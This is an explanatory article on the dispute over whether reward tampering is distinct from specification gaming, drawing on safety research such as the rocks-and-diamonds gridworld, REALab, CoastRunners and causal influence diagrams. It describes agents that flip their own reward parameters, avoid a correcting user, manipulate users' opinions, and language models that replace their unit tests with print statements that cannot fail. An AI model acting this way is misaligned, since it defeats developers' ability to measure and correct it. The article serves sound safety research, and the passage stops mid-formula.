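# Can a reward function forbid reward tampering? The dispute over tampering and specification gaming

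## How reward is defined, computed and delivered

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The designer tries to set the rewards so that an agent collecting as much as it can also does the task. This can go wrong through specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the rule that assigns reward but does not change the rule. It can also go wrong through reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with whatever produces the reward, for instance by editing the program that calculates it. Researchers disagree about how fundamental this difference is, and about whether a designer can deal with tampering as with any other unwanted behaviour, by writing a rule against it.

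Suppose a designer tries to forbid tampering through the reward function. A cleaning robot gets its reward from a program on a nearby computer, and the designer adds a line that subtracts 100 points if anyone has edited the program. The line has the same form as a penalty for breaking a vase, but it is part of the program it is meant to protect, so an edit could delete it. Whether the robot loses the 100 points depends on which program runs after the edit and what information that program receives. It therefore matters what a reward is, what calculates it, and how the number gets to the agent.

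### Markov decision processes

Most of the argument takes place inside one mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP). The standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. One of its examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each time step the robot is in a state, here its battery level (high or low), and picks an action. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, recharge. The next state depends partly on chance, since searching on a low battery may or may not drain it completely. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue it.

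Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at time t. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function R assigns a number to each state; in the textbook, the number can also depend on the action. The policy π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses a in state s, and learning consists of changing π.

The agent tries to maximise the total reward over time, and usually later rewards count for less:

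R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward eleven steps away counts for about 35% as much as one that arrives on the next step. A reward of 1 on every step, forever, has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the weight of a one-off penalty of 100 relative to those rewards depends on γ.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. How much it must include depends on the task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) suggest that the state for a robot vacuum cleaner might be the position of the dirt and the furniture, while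 for an agent acting in the world at large it may be useful to let the state be that of the entire universe, as physics conceives of it. The designer therefore chooses how detailed the state is, and much of the dispute over tampering depends on that choice.

The textbook is much less flexible about reward. It allows that an agent may know exactly how its rewards are computed, but it always places the computation outside the agent, because the computation defines the agent's task and "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This assumption is harmless for a chess program, but for a robot that shares a building with the computer that scores it, the assumption depends on locks and passwords and may be false. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls it the secure feedback assumption, which is that the reward the agent observes always matches the true one.

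### Intended, implemented and observed reward

The word "reward" can refer to three different things. The intended reward function is the rule that would reward exactly what the designer wants, and quite possibly nobody has written it down. The implemented reward function is the physical thing, whether a program, a trained model or a person, that turns information about the world into a number. The observed reward is the number the agent receives, whatever produced it.

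In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained small language models on programming puzzles. The intended reward function would reward correct solutions. The implemented one was a program that gave 0.5 if the model's code compiled and a further 3 if the code passed every test. A correct solution would therefore receive an observed reward of 3.5, but so would a wrong solution whose mistake the tests missed. The intended and implemented functions can thus differ without any tampering.

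Everitt and colleagues write all this compactly as R(S; Θ). R is a template with some blanks in it, S is the state, and Θ (theta) stands for the settings that fill the blanks. Θ∗ is the setting the designer intends, and Θₜ is the setting actually in the machine at time t. Then:

- observed reward at time t = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
- intended reward at time t = R(Sₜ; Θ∗)

The subscript t on Θ departs from the textbook by letting the implemented reward function change while the agent is running. The probability of each new setting is P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, Θ∗, Sₜ, Aₜ). It depends on Θ∗ because a user who knows what they want may correct the program, and on Aₜ because the agent's action may alter the program. The same expression covers both legitimate correction and sabotage. To separate them, Everitt and colleagues add a list of conditions that the user assumes will hold, and their formal definition of tampering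 depends on that list.

Once the reward has been computed, it must reach the agent. Simulators usually deliver it through a built-in channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. Kumar and colleagues built a three-dimensional world without such a channel. Their agent was supposed to collect apples, and its reward was represented only by the distance, along one axis, between two blocks in that world. Moving a block changed the reward the agent received without changing the rule for scoring apples. Each update placed one block relative to the other's original position, so moving the first block corrupted the reward only until the next update, while moving the second corrupted it permanently. In trials on one task, an ordinary reward-maximising agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off.

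### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their arguments with a toy world. The agent moves from square to square and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The user wants diamonds, but no rocks, in the goal area.

| | Agent | Wall | Goal area | Goal area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| | **User** | | | |
| | | **Diamond** | **Rock** | |
| **Θ rock** | | | | **Rock** |
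| **Θ diamond** | | | | |

The two squares at the lower left hold the reward parameters, which are the settings Θ of this little world. At each time step the agent observes a reward of

Θ diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the implemented reward function starts with these values reversed.

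The parameters can change in two ways. When the agent steps on the user's square, the user sets both parameters to their intended values. When the agent steps on a parameter's square, that parameter flips between −1 and +1. The agent is able to walk around the user and to step on the parameter squares, and the user is relying on it to do neither.

The formula gives these rewards per time step:

| In the goal area | Intended values | Starting values | Both at +1 |
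| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diamond | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| One rock | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| One diamond and one rock | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Two rocks | −2 | +2 | +2 |

An agent that avoids the user and steps once on the diamond parameter ends up in the right-hand column, where rocks and diamonds both give reward. According to Everitt and colleagues, the best policy for a standard agent in this world is to get both parameters to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, the agent observes a reward of +2 per step, while the intended reward is 0.

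In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an older version of the game in which, by contrast, the reward function is correct at the start. The agent corrupts it by pushing a word on the grid, so that rocks count instead of diamonds. This earns the agent more reward because there are more rocks than diamonds. The later version is arguably the harder test of an agent that must accept a correction as well as leave the settings alone.

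### How to read a causal influence diagram

Whether an agent gains anything by meddling with part of its world depends partly on what causes what. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) work this out using drawings called causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantity it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means X can affect Y. A dotted arrow into a square marks something the agent can see when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

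Their example is a system that picks posts to show to a user and gets its reward from clicks. Leaving out the information the system sees, the arrows are:

- posts → clicks
- posts → the user's later opinions → clicks
- the user's original opinions → the user's later opinions

In the diagram, the agent can have an incentive to control something only if it lies on a path that follows the arrows from the decision to the reward. The user's later opinions lie on such a path, so the system might gain by changing them, for example with posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user's clicks easier to predict. The original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the posts, so the system can't change them to increase its reward.

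The drawing also suggests a fix. If the designer rewards the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, the user's later opinions no longer affect the reward, so the system has no incentive to change them.

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, because the arrows don't indicate the size of an effect, which may be zero. If the diagram represents the causes correctly, the absence of a path rules out the incentive.

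In rocks and diamonds, the agent's first action can affect the next reward in two ways. The agent can push a diamond, which changes the state and therefore the reward (A₁ → S₂ → R₂). It can also step on a parameter, which changes the reward function itself (A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂). The user wants the agent to get reward only in the first way.

### A boat race and a video game

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of gaming, in which an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners received the game's score as its reward. Human players mostly try to finish the race, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average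 20% more than human players.

The scoring rule did not change during the race. The designers had assumed that a high score meant a good race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward, a bonus given along the way to make the real goal easier to learn. Such bonuses are safe if, roughly, they cancel out whenever the agent returns to where it began. These did not, so the agent could gain reward by going in circles.

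*Reward hacking* is a common name for any behaviour that earns high reward against the developer's intent, whether by gaming or by tampering. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) cites the documents that companies publish with their newest language models as evidence that reward hacking still occurs in these models and has sometimes caused real-world incidents.

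The usual illustration of tampering is Super Mario World, a Super Nintendo game. *Masterjun's SNES Super Mario World "arbitrary code execution, playaround" in 02:25.19* (2014) explains how a player can take over the game from inside it. The player arranges the moving objects on the screen in a particular way, then uses a glitch to create an object that the game never normally contains. When the console looks for this object's instructions, it ends up in the wrong part of its memory, jumps from there to the part that records which buttons are down, and runs the button presses as program code. Cowan reports in *Speedrunners make Super Mario World reprogram itself to play Pong, Snake* that Masterjun, with eight controllers attached, could write 48 bytes of new code per frame and used them to build playable versions of Pong and Snake inside the game.

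Masterjun's run was a demonstration that involved neither an AI nor the score. But an agent whose reward was the score could use the same bug to write any score without playing any better. Everitt and colleagues label the example "partially real" because the bug exists but the agent exploiting it is hypothetical.

Wu and Tang's models come closer to actual reward tampering. In one version of the experiment, the models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though nobody told them to. They tried this from the start and mostly failed, because they wrote new tests that their own code could not pass. After about ten training steps they went back to attempting the puzzles, with little success. From about step 25 they replaced the tests with print statements that could not fail, and this soon dominated their behaviour. Both models followed this pattern across five repetitions. Wu and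 Tang gave the models this access deliberately, to study what would happen, and they note that in practice it is generally simpler to deny a model permission to change the tests.

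## The case that tampering is a separate kind of failure

The boat that circled a lagoon and the language models that replaced their own tests both collected reward that nobody meant to give them. The argument that these are different failures starts from the different ways they increased that reward.

### Two routes to a higher reward

In the rocks and diamonds example, Everitt and colleagues want the agent to raise its reward by changing the state, not the reward parameters, because the user cares where the diamonds are and rarely cares about the parameters for their own sake. The user gains something when the reward rises because a diamond has reached the goal area, but not when it rises because a parameter has flipped and the diamonds haven't moved.

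The 2019 version of the paper puts this more generally. An agent normally meets its objective by changing the world, as when an image classifier finds the right label for a picture. A tampering agent instead changes the objective to fit the world, for instance so that every label counts as right.

Everitt and colleagues call the conditions that separate tampering from legitimate correction the intended-RF (reward function) conditions. Formally, they are a subset of state-action pairs, and the agent tampers when it makes the conditions fail. In rocks and diamonds, the conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on a parameter square. An agent that detours around the user has tampered even if it never touches a parameter, because it has kept the user from correcting the reward function.

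Claim 1 of the paper is that a standard reinforcement learning agent, meaning one that maximises observed reward, may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues only as a means to something else. Everitt and colleagues write "may" because a path in a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. In the one clear exception they give, the reward function already assigns the maximum reward to every state, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing it.

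In rocks and diamonds, a standard agent has much to gain, and its best policy breaks both conditions. The agent stays away from the user and sets both parameters to +1, so that both rocks and diamonds earn points.

*MONA* (2025) applies the rule about paths from *Agent Incentives*, which holds for diagrams with a single decision, to a training method also called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). The method leaves later rewards out of the objective for each action. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and the reward and approval that come with it. It therefore gains nothing from an edit that raises only later rewards, though it could still gain from one that raises its reward immediately.

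*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) points out that the formal work on incentives had covered only a single agent making a single decision. An agent in rocks and diamonds makes a long series of decisions, so one can apply the rule about paths there only to one action at a time.

A designer can also build the choice of path into the objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes how to train an agent only on the effects of its actions that travel along chosen causal paths. In simulation, the method compares a possible action with a baseline action, passes the difference down those paths, and leaves everything else as it would naturally be. The agent then has no incentive to use any part of the world the designer has marked as delicate, even if meddling with it would increase its reward. To prevent tampering, the designer would mark the reward parameters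 as delicate, which would require knowing where they are.

### What would fix each problem

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates gaming from tampering by their remedies. It proposes training a reward model on user feedback, then using that model's rewards to train the agent. Gaming occurs when the agent finds bad behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, and in principle a better reward model would solve it. Tampering "bypasses or changes the reward model", so making the model more accurate may not help. Developers might instead have to protect the software and hardware that run the model, along with the feedback that trains it.

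A short proof supports the claim about gaming by showing that, whenever good behaviour is possible, some reward function makes it optimal. Let H be the set of histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as the user intends. If H is not empty, some reward function gives the agent reward every few steps if and only if its history is in H. Any optimal policy for that reward function produces a history in H with probability 1.

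The proof doesn't show that a reward model can learn this function from a feasible amount of feedback. Leike and colleagues say that uncertainty about whether gaming can be overcome in practice is possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. They intend the proof to cover a wide class of problems, including agents that disable their own monitoring. But it assumes that the chosen function keeps supplying the rewards, which reward-function tampering would prevent.

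An experiment with Atari games, which Leike and colleagues reproduce, shows why the reward model needs to keep improving. The experimenters trained a reward model, froze it, and used it to train a new agent. Over time, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score plummeted. If the reward model had kept learning alongside the agent, the user could have noticed the exploit and given feedback against it.

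That remedy works only if the user's feedback gets through. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues warned that the agent might stop the user from giving feedback while it kept exploiting the flaw, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raised its reward. Unlike an agent that only games the reward function, one that tampers may leave the user unable to correct it. This is probably the best practical reason to distinguish the two, whatever they are called.

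Each problem can also occur without the other. The scoring rule in the boat race was wrong from the start and never changed, while the rule in the older version of rocks and diamonds was right until the agent changed it. Solving one problem may therefore not solve the other. An agent could still overwrite a perfect reward function, and Everitt and colleagues say that their methods for removing the incentive to tamper leave open how to specify a good reward function.

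Leike and colleagues were less sure that tampering would matter much. They called the existing examples, such as the Super Mario World bug, somewhat contrived, and thought a lot would depend on whether programmers followed good practice and avoided such errors.

### Why security might not be enough

Tampering would be an ordinary computer security problem if good practice were always enough. Everitt and colleagues accept that a designer can isolate or encrypt the reward function, but they do not expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They would rather remove the agent's reason to tamper, so that its ability to tamper no longer matters. One of their proposals is current-reward optimisation, in which the agent uses its current reward function to score predicted futures.

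More capable agents are better at gaming too. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight error in the specification that a poorer algorithm would never have found. Once the designer has corrected an error in the reward function, no agent can exploit that error, however capable it is. But the corrected function is still stored somewhere. Krakovna and colleagues observe that any task specification has a physical form, such as a program on a computer or preferences in a person's head, and that an agent acting in the real world can potentially alter it.

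This argument is fairly convincing about what happens in the limit, but much less informative about any particular system. Everitt and colleagues study incentives because these indicate how agents would behave as their capability increased, and they acknowledge that behaviour in practice also depends on the training algorithm, the training data and even the random seed. Wu and Tang's language models also provide little evidence about how well defences hold, because the experimenters had given them permission to overwrite the tests.

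Most simulators can't provide evidence either, because no action in them can corrupt the reward channel. An agent could pass every test in such a simulator and still tamper once it could. This is partly why Kumar and colleagues built REALab, the world with movable blocks. They propose it as a unit test, a routine check that developers can run on an agent design before using it where tampering is possible.

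### How the line has moved

The distinction would be more convincing if its defenders had always drawn it the same way. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (June 2018), Everitt and Hutter drew a causal graph that separated the agent's intended influence on the state from its unintended influence on the reward function, the reward signal and the observation. They then asked whether each function in the graph could be misspecified and whether it could be modified. They treated the boat race as a case of a misspecified reward function. Their case of a modified one was an agent that normally receives updates from its manufacturer but writes its own update to replace its reward function. They thought that no source of misalignment was significantly more benign than the others.

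Earlier researchers had mostly studied such problems one at a time, with a separate mathematical model for each. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the 2018 report as a first step towards treating them together. With the 2018 report's graphs, researchers still needed separate theorems to show what an agent had an incentive to do, whereas they can work this out directly from an influence diagram.

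In November 2018 Leike and colleagues presented gaming and tampering as two kinds of reward hacking. They counted interfering with the reward model's observations as tampering, but listed inputs constructed to fool the reward model under gaming, even though the agent would have to create those inputs in its environment. Everitt and Hutter had already described a case like this, in which a factory robot puts up coloured tape so that its reward function registers the task as done. They had classed it as corruption of the observation, which would make it tampering under Leike and colleagues' scheme.

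The 2019 version of Everitt and colleagues' paper divided tampering into three subtypes, depending on whether the agent interferes with the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or its input. It presented all three as distinct from gaming, but a later section says that input tampering can be seen as a special case of gaming, because the agent exploits the reward function's inability to determine the true state.

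In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues classed all tampering as specification gaming. They listed it as one of three challenges, along with capturing the human concept of a task and avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain. They reasoned that designers commonly assume the agent can't affect the task specification. If this is false, an agent that tampers is exploiting a mistaken assumption. On this view, it is doing the same sort of thing as the simulated robot in one of their examples, which was supposed to learn to walk but exploited a bug in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

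The 2021 version of the tampering paper again separates tampering from gaming, although three of its four authors had also written that post. It says that tampering "excludes" gaming. It now has two main types of tampering, input tampering and reward-function tampering, and the second now includes tampering with feedback. But the paper also calls input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", so read literally, it puts input tampering both inside and outside the category of tampering.

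In 2018, Everitt and Hutter gave the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and uses it to appear to be at its destination. They classed this as a misspecified observation function. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues listed the same example as input tampering.

Almost all the difficulty in separating tampering from gaming concerns the inputs to the program that computes the reward. Everyone agrees that an agent has tampered if it overwrites that program, although Krakovna and colleagues call this a kind of gaming as well. When an agent feeds the program false information, the two main ways of drawing the line lead to different classifications. The program stays the same, which suggests gaming, but the remedy is different from the usual one for gaming. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues argued that basing rewards on the agent's own beliefs about the state would deal with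 input tampering but would not help against other kinds of gaming.

Later papers have followed different versions. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) calls reward tampering an advanced form of specification gaming, as the 2020 post does. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses the division between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input, and counts both a falsified report and a hidden observation as input tampering.

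*Alignment Tampering* (2026) treats reward hacking and reward tampering separately and adds a third category. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model on people's judgments of a model's answers. In the new category, the model influences the reward function in a way that reinforces an unwanted behaviour, such as promoting a brand, rather than to get more reward. A definition of tampering as a way to get high reward would exclude this, though the damage to the reward function might be just as bad.

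### Do mechanism variables give the line a firmer basis?

Researchers who study causality have since developed a tool that looks well suited to the problem. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) divides the variables in a causal model into object-level variables and mechanism variables. Object-level variables describe what happens, and each has a mechanism variable that sets how it depends on the other object-level variables.

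Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese are object-level variables. The chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right belong to the mechanisms. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If someone changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change, its best choice becomes left.

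This definition is not about tampering, but it might apply. The reward would be an object-level variable, and the rule that computes it from the state would be its mechanism. A gaming agent would change only the state, while a tampering agent would change the mechanism. The distinction between gaming and tampering would then follow from the structure of the model and wouldn't require a list of the user's assumptions.

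Unfortunately, the mathematics doesn't allow for an action that edits the reward function. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that works out the arrows in a model from experiments. In each experiment, the experimenter holds all but two variables fixed and checks whether changing one affects the other. The experimenter has to say beforehand which variables are mechanisms, and the algorithm stops with an error if it finds an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism. An action that edits the reward function would require such an arrow. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses a more recent definition with the same limitation, because the mechanisms follow a separate causal model that doesn't include object-level events.

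To model tampering, one therefore has to make the reward parameters object-level variables, like the positions of the diamonds, as Everitt and colleagues' diagrams already do. But then nothing in the mathematics marks the parameters as the reward function. The modeller has to label them, and Everitt and colleagues accept that one can't identify reward-function tampering in a standard MDP without this extra interpretation.

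Kenton and colleagues also found a fault in the method of reading incentives from diagrams. They returned to the proposal to use predicted clicks as the reward for the system that picks posts, which was supposed to remove the system's incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers usually train the model that predicts clicks on data from past users. If posts changed people's opinions in a different way, the data would differ, so the predicted clicks would too, and the system would learn to pick different posts. In that sense it would still be adapting to its influence on people. The original conclusion could be right if the developers obtained the predictions in some other way, but the same diagram fits both cases, so developers can't tell from the diagram alone whether the incentive is gone.

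They give another example, a common design called actor-critic. One component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the other, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. If the modeller treats only the critic as an agent, the diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although in practice it is trying to influence both.

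In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only if no arrows lead into any mechanism except those for the agents' decisions. Rocks and diamonds seems to meet this condition, as long as the parameters are object-level variables, because fixed rules determine how each step changes them. A system whose reward model learns from people's reactions might well not meet it. Some of this criticism comes from people who had used the diagrams to analyse tampering, since Everitt and Kumar co-wrote the paper.

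The new framework does help with a different part of the question, whether the agent is tampering on purpose. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently, and suggest using this as a test for goal-directed influence. In rocks and diamonds, an experimenter could disconnect the parameter squares, so that stepping on them did nothing, and then train the agent again. If the agent had been stepping on them to get more reward, it should stop going out of its way to do so, but if it had only been crossing them on the way to somewhere else, it should carry on. The retraining is essential because a trained policy is usually frozen and can't respond to the change, which is why Kenton and colleagues count the training process as part of the agent. However, the experimenter must decide which squares hold the reward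 function before running the test.

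## The case that the line depends on who draws it

Critics think the distinction between tampering and gaming depends mostly on how someone decides which squares hold the reward function. Another person could look at the same agent on the same grid and see a clever move rather than tampering.

Much of the criticism is about wireheading, an older and looser word that overlaps with tampering. The word alludes to experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains. Everitt and colleagues recount one from 1954, in which rats could press a button to stimulate their pleasure centre and soon forgot to eat and sleep. In AI, the word covers anything from overwriting a reward counter to fooling a sensor.

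Whether the line is principled depends on what one wants from it. One might want it to be sharp, with no borderline cases; observer-independent, so that its position depends only on the agent and its surroundings; or useful to a designer choosing a remedy. A line can have one of these properties without the others. Day and night have no sharp border, for instance, but drivers still use the difference to decide when to switch on their headlights.

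### One grid, two descriptions

The 2019 version of rocks and diamonds borrows from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player can change some of the rules by pushing around the words that state them. Everitt and colleagues call it tampering when the agent pushes the reward word so that rocks count instead of diamonds. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who knew the game, would have called it "a perfectly legitimate way to play". Flo, who reviewed the work alongside Shah, expected the difference between changing the reward signal and changing a state that also affects the reward to be "very fuzzy in real problems".

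Suppose the grid holds three rocks and one diamond. Let x be the positions of the rocks and the diamond, and let θ be the position of the word. The agent's reward depends on both. We can treat x as the state and θ as a parameter of the reward function, or we can treat x and θ together as the state and the reward function as a fixed rule that takes both as input.

| | θ is a setting | θ is part of the state |
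| --- | --- | --- |
| When the word moves, the reward function | changes | stays the same |
| Pushing the word is | tampering | an ordinary move |
| Best reward per step with the word left alone | 1 | 1 |
| Best reward per step after pushing the word | 3 | 3 |

The available actions, their consequences and the rewards are the same under both descriptions, so the best policy is also the same. Nothing the agent does or receives could show which description is right. This is why Everitt and colleagues accept that tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP".

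Their definition of input tampering has a similar gap. An agent tampers with the input if it changes the relationship between the features that matter for the task and what the reward function observes beyond an intended range. The range is necessary because an agent that shares a camera with its reward function changes this relationship every time it turns its head. The restriction to features that matter is necessary because an agent that holds a picture in front of the camera doesn't change the camera's relationship to the world as a whole. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The picture counts as tampering only because someone has decided that the camera is there to show, say, diamonds.

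Researchers run into the same problem with language models. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner distinguishes AI systems that try to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by tampering, from systems that find unintended solutions to their tasks. A reader brought up a system that was asked to speed up a function and instead overwrote the timer to return zero. The reader wasn't sure which kind of case this was and suspected the distinction might not be very natural. Another reader counted the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, but agreed there were probably edge cases.

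One might try to define tampering by behaviour, without any labels. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) define an agent as vulnerable to wireheading if it would choose to act differently from an agent that has no access to its own internal parts. In their simulations, the agent searched a grid for a square that dispensed reward. The grid also had a blue square that corrupted the agent's reward or observations in one of several ways. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went for the blue square, while weaker ones sometimes failed to.

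This definition requires someone to say which parts are internal. Majha and colleagues also describe the boundary between the state and the observation as a "difficult modeling choice", and loosely count as observation whatever part of the world directly affects the agent's sensors. They still need someone to label the parts, but now as state or observation.

*Clarifying wireheading terminology* may offer a better test, which is whether the problem could arise for an agent outside its world and connected to it only by fixed channels for actions, observations and rewards. Such an agent could still game a badly written reward function. It could also tamper with the function's inputs if they reflected the world imperfectly. But it couldn't reach the reward function to change it. Whether an agent can reach a particular computer isn't a matter of opinion, so this test is a step towards a line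 that doesn't depend on who draws it.

The post gives the *Baba Is You* gridworld as an example of reward-function tampering, but by the post's own test the agent there is only gaming, much as Shah thought. The program that plays in the gridworld is outside it, so it can push the word but can't touch the code that reads the word and calculates the reward. By the same test, a robot that edits a program on a nearby computer is tampering. Everitt and colleagues could answer that pushing the word stands for something like hacking into the computer that holds the reward function. That seems fair, but then whether the agent is tampering depends on the situation they have in mind and can't be determined from the grid alone.

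Shah's verdict also relies on what the makers of *Baba Is You* wanted players to do, which is outside the grid. The user in the gridworld wanted diamonds. So both sides appeal to somebody's intentions, and they disagree because they have different people in mind.

### The inspector and the button

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, gives an example in which only the intentions change. Developers build an AI system and invite a person to help test it. The person presses a button if the system seems to be behaving well, and the system's reward depends entirely on the button. The system tricks the person into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading.

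Now suppose the person is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away. The system behaves exactly as before, but it is now doing what the developers want, because pressing the button is the goal and no longer a stand-in for good behaviour. Armstrong concluded that wireheading exists only relative to what people actually want to achieve.

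This rules out a line that is fully independent of the observer. But it isn't a reason to merge tampering with gaming, because gaming depends on people's intentions in the same way. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead. This is a failure for someone who wants the blocks stacked. But researchers who only want to test how well an algorithm finds reward, as when they use Atari games as a benchmark, don't mind if it exploits a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues put such surprises on a spectrum from the flipped block to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which astonished experts and proved pivotal. They say they have no objective way to distinguish the bad surprises from the good ones.

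Relativity to a goal is also less worrying than it sounds, because once the developers have settled what they want and what they are relying on the system not to do, whether the system did it is a matter of fact. Everitt and colleagues allow for this relativity with their intended-RF conditions. If the developers want the inspector fooled, "the system does not fool the inspector" is not among the conditions, so fooling the inspector is not tampering.

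A problem remains when people disagree or haven't made up their minds. The inspector would presumably have a different view of whether the system had cheated. Developers who never considered that a trick was possible can't expect a clear answer when they look back at what they intended.

### Barometers under domes

Even with a fixed goal, the line may not be sharp. In *Defining AI wireheading* (Armstrong, 2019), an AI system that controls the weather has the task of increasing air pressure. The system is clearly wireheading if it rewrites its own reward counter, threatens the people who decide its reward, takes over the world's barometers and sets them to read high, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. If it instead fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the outcome is terrible, but the air pressure really has increased, and Armstrong doesn't count this as a typical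 case of wireheading.

Armstrong's definition of wireheading depends on size. An agent wireheads if it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" instead of moving towards the goal, so that the channel no longer measures the goal as people intended. A barometer and the air just around it count as narrow because they are tiny compared with the atmosphere, but the carbon dioxide is not, so releasing it is a different kind of failure.

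But suppose the domes grow until they merge and a single dome covers the Earth. Pumping air into that dome wouldn't be wireheading, because the pressure would have risen everywhere. Somewhere along the way the behaviour stopped being wireheading, but there is no particular dome size at which that happens. Armstrong accepted this from the start, and wanted a definition that gave clear cases at both ends with some ambiguous ones in between.

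The boat race is one of the ambiguous cases. Armstrong thought the boat was probably not wireheading, because its world contains little apart from steering round and hitting targets, which is what the designers wanted it to do. If an agent earned a high score by going round in circles in SimCity, a game about building and running a whole city, the argument for calling it wireheading would be stronger, because the score should reflect much more. On this definition, whether an exploit counts as wireheading can depend on how rich the game is, even if the agent behaves the same way.

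A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the example of growing domes is misleading. Someone can imagine a dome of any size, but an agent builds what its goal requires, and a small change in the goal can completely change the plan. An agent that wants high barometer readings will build small domes, while one that wants high pressure everywhere will build one enormous dome. The commenter said that no reasonably simple goal between these two calls for medium-sized domes.

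In Armstrong's example, if the city had a hundred barometers, an agent that cared only about the readings might find it easier to cover the whole city with one dome than to build a hundred small ones. Its goal would be the same either way, so classifying agents by their goals, rather than by the size of what they build, removes most of the ambiguity. However, this requires knowing the agent's goal, which is far harder to observe than a dome.

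It also helps only when the two kinds of behaviour come from different goals. Krakovna and colleagues consider a system that directs traffic and is rewarded for satisfying its users' preferences. It can give people useful directions to where they want to go. It can also nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach, so that their preferences become easier to satisfy. Krakovna and colleagues treat this nudging as manipulating the representation of the objective, which in this case is in the users' heads, but they see "no clear distinction" between nudging users and giving them useful directions. Both serve the single goal of satisfying users, and a suggestion such as "the beach will be crowded, try the park" could be either or a bit of both.

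The traffic system is probably the strongest case against a sharp line. A designer can point to the walls around the barometers or the file that contains a reward program, but people's preferences have no such boundary. They change all the time in response to information, and a system that never influenced them could hardly give advice. A designer could still list the acceptable influences, as Everitt and colleagues list the conditions the user is relying on, but would have to decide the very cases that people find hard to judge.

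### One formal model for both failures

Some of the researchers who later defended the distinction had earlier built a model that ignores it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, introduced the corrupt-reward Markov decision process. It adds one ingredient to an ordinary MDP, a corruption function C. If r(s) is the intended reward in state s, then

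observed reward in s = C(s, r(s)).

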